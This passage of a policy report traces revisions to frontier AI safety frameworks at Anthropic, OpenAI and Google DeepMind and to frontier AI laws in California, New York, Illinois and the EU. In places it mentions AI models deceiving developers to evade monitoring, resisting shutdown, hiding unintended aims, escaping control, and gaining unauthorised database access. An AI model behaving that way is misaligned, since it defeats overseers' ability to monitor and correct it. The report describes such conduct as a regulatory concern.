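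In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders, whoever they worked for. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reason is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied it, to its model Claude Opus 4.

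Other changes are harder to classify as stricter or looser. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the higher biological threshold concerned weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Since May 2026 it has also covered weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19, which makes it stricter. But the model must now also be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds") and see the work through from design to use. A model that gave an expert team substantial help without replacing a specialist might have crossed the earlier threshold but not the current one.

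### The research threshold

Companies say they revise thresholds partly because they specified the early ones badly. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research supports this explanation. In February 2026 the company said a model would cross it by being able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' output or doubling progress itself. The second is harder because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the results. In April Anthropic said it meant doubling progress.

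In the policy's worked example, computing power and algorithms each make training three times as effective in a normal year, so together they make it nine times as effective. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Under the new wording, the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of self-accelerating progress. The new wording is clearer, but it lets a company whose research depends heavily on AI stay below the threshold.

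METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before the filing and said that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold.

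Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But this makes it unclear what the finding triggers. The policy's duties to delay and to obtain outside review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it.

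### Dropping the pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, stated that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

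Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

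The strength of this argument depends on how close the rivals are. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without handing the lead to anyone less careful, and Anthropic's policy recognises this. It keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
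- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The policy requires no delay between these two situations, when a reckless competitor is close behind. Both duties also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Reaching the biological weapons threshold alone never triggers either duty, because "highly capable" refers only to automated research.

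OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another company released a riskier model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework lets OpenAI lower its standards, whereas Anthropic's two conditions oblige Anthropic to keep its standards high. In practice the result could be the same, because under either framework one careless company can free a careful one from its strictest duty.

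#### Whether the promise ever constrained Anthropic

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some thought that every laboratory's safety promises were now worthless. They argue that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws the promise as that moment approaches was never bound by it.

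The timing gives them some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to show confidently that its models were below one of its research thresholds, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic could also have made the argument about rivals in 2023, when it already had several. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, describes a strategy of getting competitors to copy responsible practices through example and competition for staff. Few if any had copied the pause commitment firmly enough to make Anthropic feel safe in keeping it.

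But the policy as a whole did constrain the company. Anthropic built and applied the ASL-3 protections under it, and says the policy forced different parts of the company to do difficult work they might otherwise have put off. The critics' argument therefore applies to the clause on halting and much less to the clauses on safeguards. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons, which at least let others object, when it could have kept the clause and quietly interpreted it so loosely that it had no effect.

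Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it chose. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

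Anthropic was under heavy criticism at the time. A statement about its risk-taking, issued the day before it first sold shares to the public, had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisation that led the protest. The delay suggests that a company can hold back without having promised to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss, since its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Nobody outside the company can make it continue the pause. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants laws that would slow every leading company together.

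Version 3.4 similarly says that the best way to implement the industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic has turned much of its most demanding promise into a proposal for regulation. If codes are steps towards law, one would expect a company to do this with a clause that would put it at too great a disadvantage if it followed it alone. A sceptic would reply that the proposal requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody enacts it.

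### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI's first framework, OpenAI (2023), was a draft that the company labelled "beta". It barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The two rules are closer than the labels suggest, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 labels describe what a model can do before safeguards. The important question is how well the safeguards have to work, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, finds the new text too vague on this point to be much of a commitment. It also finds the new structure clearer and welcomes the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, which the old framework had covered in a single sentence.

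OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It argued that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and said it would deal with them through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring how people use its models. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the old "critical" level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such an ability could plainly do severe harm, so OpenAI's argument is stronger for removing the lower levels than for removing the top one.

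Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision about much the same danger. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, in September 2025, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) explains as substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind told Axios that it tests for this partly through studies with human participants.

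Google DeepMind has revised its framework mostly by adding to it. The first version, Google DeepMind (2024), covered autonomy, biological risks, hacking and automated AI research. The second, Google DeepMind (2025), addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. Version 3.0 also addressed models that might resist being shut down, and required explicit decisions on whether a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which give earlier warning in some areas, and a higher security standard called Level 2+. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes both changes as improvements but calls the new governance section "thin", because the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

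### Outside reviewers and grades

Anthropic has gone further on outside review. Since version 3.0 of its policy, an independent reviewer must see the nearly complete text of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, reviewers have needed the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also ask for a review when the policy does not require one.

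Anthropic still largely controls when review becomes compulsory, because it decides whether a model is highly capable, and a reviewer can criticise a decision but cannot stop it. Even so, METR's November review shows that the arrangement can produce public disagreement. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings.

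Anthropic has slightly narrowed internal scrutiny. In version 3.0, it promised all staff with ordinary clearance a complete copy of each Risk Report. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive a complete copy, and the rest see a version with a few omissions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. Version 3.4 also requires the company to disclose every omission from the public version.

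Stelling and colleagues have produced the most detailed grading of the frameworks so far, and they ranked Anthropic first. They supported every score with a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can see where it lost marks. They took their criteria from older high-risk industries because the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. But they published the scores in December 2025, when Anthropic's policy still contained the pause and before Google DeepMind's latest revision. Anthropic's rewrite weakened the halt and strengthened outside review, so it could have raised or lowered the company's score.

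Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary frameworks from the documents they write to satisfy new laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. This separation allows a company to revise its voluntary document without necessarily changing the one regulators read.

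## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, 2024–2026

The California law behind those compliance documents was the first state statute written specifically for frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, both of which had been voluntary. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's ban was dropped in negotiations with its governor.

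### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that replaced it, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols that included cybersecurity, reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and the ability to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

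The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train such a model.

The penalties applied if a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A first offence could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later offences up to 30 per cent.

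SB 1047's ban on release resembled the promise that companies had made in Seoul a few months earlier, but the bill would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to decide whether the risk was too high.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, but he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

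The first of these reasons cannot explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, because most of that law's duties also apply only to the largest developers. The objections make more sense together, because covering the wrong models does less damage when a law mainly requires disclosure than when it imposes heavy duties.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that wrote it. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

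The working group proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". It argued that the state should let companies design their own precautions because they know the most about their models. In return, companies should disclose their evidence and let outsiders check it. The group cited the tobacco industry as a warning because cigarette companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. It also recommended that lawmakers focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

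Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed some of the group's recommendations more closely than others. The group wanted developers to report serious incidents and users to be able to report them too, and SB 53 provides for both. It also wanted the state to be able to change which models the law covered, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature. The group also raised the need for independent evaluation. SB 53 requires a company to explain its approach to using outside assessors but does not require it to use any.

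The law openly builds on the voluntary frameworks. In the text that GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature finds that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent and insufficient, so the state needed to make it mandatory. These findings are evidence that lawmakers took a clause from a voluntary code because they thought it worth having.

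### How SB 53 works

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that is meant to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must then take these steps:

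1. Write a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
2. Publish the framework and comply with it. The company may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it has removed and why.
3. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outsiders took part.
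4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
5. Review the framework at least once a year.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

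The law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but it does not set how low the risk must be or how good the safeguards must be. It is enforceable because developers must follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general has to show only that a company did not do what its framework said, whereas under Marchant's proposal the Federal Trade Commission would have to show deception. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a smaller share for the leading ones.

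Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones seem to face no fine for failing to do so.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

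These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. An authority may therefore hear of a stolen model only after it has lost most of its chance to prevent an injury. The only incident that must be reported even if no harm results is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

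The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if it has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and pass the reports to directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

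### When a company weakens its framework

A company's framework might promise not to release a model that can help novices build a biological weapon if outside testers can still bypass the model's safeguards. If the company releases such a model anyway, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. But the release is legal if the company first changes that clause to let executives weigh the remaining risk against the benefits.

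A company that changes its framework must publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could rewrite a clause, release a model under the new wording and publish that wording afterwards. In the meantime, the law would still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

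If a company weakens its framework, the new version must still address all ten subjects, and critics can compare it with the old one. But the company can keep a section on thresholds while raising every threshold in it. Britain's 1978 regulations also left the details to guidance, but an official advisory group wrote that guidance, whereas in California the regulated company writes its own framework.

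Because Anthropic's compliance documents are separate from its voluntary policy, dropping its commitment to pause did not necessarily change its legal duties. Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, and a company with two documents can make an ambitious promise in the voluntary one and a more cautious one in the document the attorney general can enforce.

### New York's two versions

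New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost clauses at two stages. The bill introduced in 2025 required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors, but the version the legislature passed in June had neither provision.

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was still much stricter than SB 53. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and, on request, show the attorney general its safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. Violations carried penalties of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that,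 and a court could also order a company to stop.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lawmakers had reportedly agreed to make changes she wanted when they returned in January. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

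The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original rules with a text close to SB 53. It removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and postponed the start to 1 January 2027. The original rules were due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law. New York may therefore have had a ban on unreasonably risky models in force for the eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

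The amendment also replaced New York's definition of an incident with California's narrower one. The 2025 text covered theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of its controls and a model acting autonomously. A company had to report any of these if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the deadline now applies to far fewer events.

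Some of the changes strengthened oversight. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and may consider requiring further reports. No Californian agency has these powers under SB 53. Large developers pay for the office. They must also file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office collects no safety evidence through it and the act gives the office no ground for refusing a dangerous model.

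### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 restored the clause that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate had voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly repeats SB 53 but uses New York's 72-hour deadline and company registration. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

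The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The company must give the auditor the unredacted documents it needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have enough authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

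The annual audit is a real outside check, and none of the three companies' voluntary frameworks had required one every year, but it has two weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors. The auditor also checks only whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with low standards could pass every year. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the whole audit report, whereas Illinois entitles its attorney general only to a redacted one.

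Like California, Illinois prevents its cities from passing their own rules on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois law reserves AI regulation exclusively to the state. Cambridge could make the NIH Guidelines binding in 1977 because no state or federal law prevented it. A city in California or Illinois could not impose a stricter AI safety framework today.

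#### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors with standards for independence, integrity and transparency. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written before the final amendments to SB 813, describes a new commission that would publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for safety practices well beyond it.

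The two laws create a supply of auditors without creating much demand for them, because SB 53 still does not require large developers to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit but describes a qualified auditor only in general terms. An Illinois company could reasonably use California's register to find one, and if California later adds an audit requirement to SB 53, it will already have rules about who may carry out the audit.

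### Which clauses changed

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million training cost | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million computing cost | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Publish and follow | Required before release | Publish and follow | Publish and follow from 2028 |
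| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| What triggers an incident report | Not compared here | Mostly actual harm | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Usual reporting deadline | Not compared here | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
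| Whistleblower clause | Yes | Yes, for risk staff | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

The table omits a smaller category of frontier model in the RAISE Act as passed, which covered models trained on a larger model's output. Such a model could qualify at a computing cost of only $5 million. The later texts have no equivalent category, so they cover such a model only if its own training passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

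### Lobbying or realism

One explanation for the missing clauses is that the industry had them removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and three other business groups would accept it only with amendments. The September 2025 version dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower clauses and no longer made assessments of internal use public.

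The alternative explanation is that lawmakers kept the provisions they could pass and enforce. SB 1047, a more ambitious bill, had been vetoed in 2024. A court would have had little guidance for applying a ban on "unreasonable risk", since the companies themselves score poorly on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Proving that a company ignored a written procedure is easier. Audits also need qualified auditors, and in 2025 California had no system for recognising them.

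Each explanation accounts for some of the cuts. Lowering the fine and excluding contractors, who may see the same dangers as employees, look like concessions because neither change makes the law easier to enforce. The enforcement argument is stronger for cutting the release ban, though it isn't decisive. British inspectors have long enforced a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable", and they used GMAG's guidance to decide what that duty required. American courts could have used the companies' frameworks in much the same way.

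The legislative votes also complicate the argument about what could pass. The Assembly committee approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 while the bill still required the audit. New York's full legislature passed the release ban, so the obstacle there was getting the governor's agreement. We cannot tell from the texts whether governors listened to the companies or shared their doubts for other reasons.

Illinois is the best evidence that the audit, at least, was politically possible, because lawmakers there kept it while making concessions. The Daily Herald reports that amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency raised concerns. Legislators also postponed the main duties by a year.

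Some companies wanted these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged legislators to use the state bills to build a "de facto" national standard. For a developer that already publishes a framework, three nearly identical laws cost less to comply with than three different ones, and they require its competitors to do the same work. DNA manufacturers sought mandatory screening for a similar reason. Newsom also had a national standard in mind when he signed SB 53, which he described as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

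### Enforcement

Of the three laws, only California's had its main duties in force by December 2026. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, so someone who thinks a company has released a model in breach of its own framework can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty. The New York and Illinois laws also give the public no right to sue.

SB 53 leaves companies' other legal duties intact, so a person injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence and cite the developer's published framework as evidence of the care it had promised. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53 itself and recover their legal fees.

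Outsiders can check some of a company's conduct from its framework, its model reports and its reasons for any change. They cannot see incident reports, whistleblower reports to the state or the summaries on internal use, all of which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce anonymised summaries every year, but only from 1 January 2027, so the California law's first year has produced few official figures for judging it. New York's equivalent duty begins a year after California's, and Illinois's first report is due by 1 January 2029.

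Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues review the law for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They consider it a "critical first step", mainly because it will generate evidence for later policy. They also say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the California Report and has since joined Anthropic. He is partly assessing his own work, so the paper's criticisms carry more weight than its praise.

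The Carnegie review gives the example of AI models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53's definition of an incident, a developer would not have to report this if the model injured no one, caused no catastrophic damage and did not deceive the developer. The RAISE Act as passed probably would have required a report if the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm.

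The statute itself also includes little of the "verify" half of the design. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that companies send it, but SB 53 does not empower it to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Companies must keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years, but the law does not expressly allow the office to request them. The reviewers add that California will have to respond to AI systems that automate AI research, the subject of a further proposal in the state that November. For now, SB 53 requires a company to address that danger only as far as it falls within the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and only in the way the company's own framework provides.

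## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets short, general duties for developers of the most capable models. The EU then had outside experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet those duties. California, New York and Illinois instead require AI companies to follow safety frameworks that the companies write themselves.

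Lawmakers were already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they responded by adding these duties as separate rules for general-purpose AI, as Uuk recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*.

### What Articles 55 and 56 require

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives the definition. The risk must be specific to highly capable models and have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model carries such a risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then:

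- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are binding but vague. Article 55 does not define adequate security or mention safety frameworks, capability thresholds or outside testers.

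Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had to have a code ready by 2 May 2025. *Article 56* allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the drafters had not finished by 2 August or if the office judged the result inadequate. Companies therefore had a reason to help produce a code they could accept. The Commission can also give an approved code "general validity" throughout the Union.

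Signing the code changes how a company demonstrates compliance, but not its duties under Article 55. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. A company that does not sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing gives a company less protection than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for formal European standards. According to the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a faithful signatory had broken the law.

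### Nine months of drafting

In autumn 2024, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bengio had signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Marta Ziosi, one of the six vice-chairs, later co-wrote the Carnegie review of California's law.

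About a thousand people took part, including company staff, academics and campaigners. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs" and faced legal constraints. The security clause was one of those that became more flexible. The March draft set SL3 as the minimum for companies, a level the research organisation RAND defined for defence against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside attackers without state backing. A company that skips one of the code's listed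 measures must find another way to achieve the same result.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require external evaluation and that the idea was controversial in Europe as well as in American states. Even so, the code's March draft normally required external evaluation before release, and the final text kept the requirement.

### What the code took from company frameworks

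The code's first commitment is to write a safety framework, as the leading companies had already done and others had promised to do at Seoul. The drafters kept the basic design of these frameworks but made most parts more demanding.

| Clause | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Code of practice, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one | Write one that is at least state of the art; reassess it at least yearly | Strengthened |
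| Risk thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets measurable tiers and adds a safety margin | Strengthened |
| Halt | Do not develop or deploy if risk stays above the threshold | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Kept |
| Outside evaluation | Explain outsiders' role, if any | Required before release, with two exceptions | Strengthened |
| Incident reports | No deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days | Strengthened |
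| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Set a security goal; use listed measures or equivalents | Made more precise |
| Publication | Publish the framework | Give the AI Office the full text; publish a summary if necessary | Weakened for the public |

Suppose again that testers find a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the code, the company compares this result with the risk tiers it has already defined. It allows a margin for error, since the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may bypass its safeguards. If the company then judges the risk unacceptable, it must not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

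When the developer releases the model, it must normally give the AI Office a full report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. California requires only a published summary.

The halt is close to the bans on risky releases that California and New York dropped. It remains in the code even though Anthropic, a signatory, has dropped the pause from its own policy. The halt's main weakness is that each company decides what counts as an acceptable risk. A company might try to make that definition depend on what rivals are doing, as Anthropic's policy partly does. But it would have to justify the definition to a regulator, which no company has to do under its own voluntary framework.

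The requirement for measurable tiers addresses the vague risk limits that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, and the company must estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. These rules make it harder to define a threshold so vaguely that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, but a company can still set its tiers too high.

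#### Evaluators, incidents and publication

A company can release a model without an outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter while there are few evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

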